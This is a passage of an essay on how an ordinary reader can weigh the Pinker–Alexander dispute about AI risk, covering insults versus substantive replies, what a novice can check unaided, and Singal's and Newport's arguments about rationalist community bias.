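Alexander's insults are harsher and more open than Pinker's, which are easier to disown because they are milder and aimed at a group. Readers will probably hold Alexander's against him more, since people tend to distrust aggressive speakers, but the difference in manners doesn't show who is right about AI. Both men used ridicule and gave substantive replies. Under the illustrative rates in the calculation about ridicule and replies, each would have the same 70 percent chance of a strong case, so these two signs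 alone would give a novice no reason to favor either man.

### What an ordinary reader can judge

A patient reader with no expertise can make many of the useful checks on this exchange. Such a reader can see that Alexander answered the claim about omniscience, that Pinker denied a narrower charge than the one against him, that chatbots can now count trophies, and that 2027 and 2030 are different years. These checks show that each man made at least one good reply and at least one unfair remark.

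Other questions need technical judgment, such as whether a common factor in today's test scores will still hold for much stronger systems, how much an AI could discover without experiments, and whether training produces systems that balance their goals. A novice can check that Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, but would find it hard to judge whether the study supports everything he concludes from it. It makes sense to leave those rows open or ask specialists about them, rather than give them to whoever won the others.

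Around the end of September 2026, while Pinker and Alexander were still arguing, Singal warned ordinary readers against three kinds of silly argument that he thought were spreading. One, which he calls the "Weirdo Argument", starts from the fact that many people who worry about AI come from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where polyamory and other unusual ways of living are more common than elsewhere. Singal says this doesn't really matter and isn't a reason to dismiss their claims without examining them. If Alexander's description of Pinker's posts is accurate, the remark about "unconventional lifestyles" was a Weirdo Argument.

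Singal admits that he donates to effective altruist causes, knows some of the people involved and may be biased. He describes himself as "pretty worried" and says he can't be more exact. These admissions are more candid than most of what either side has written. His advice matches the step of crossing out insults and labels, but a reader who learns only what to ignore still has to find the arguments and see who answered them.

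His main example also contains more than stereotyping. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in The New York Times that some AI leaders talk about apocalypse because rationalists always talk that way, rather than because they have seen evidence that outsiders lack. He contrasted them with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Singal rightly objects that Huang sells the chips that AI runs on and has more reason than anyone to calm people down. But Newport's point about rationalists is relevant if it is true. People who learned the same expectations from the same community are not independent witnesses, whatever their private lives are like, so a novice can ignore the polyamory and still ask what evidence each of them has seen firsthand.
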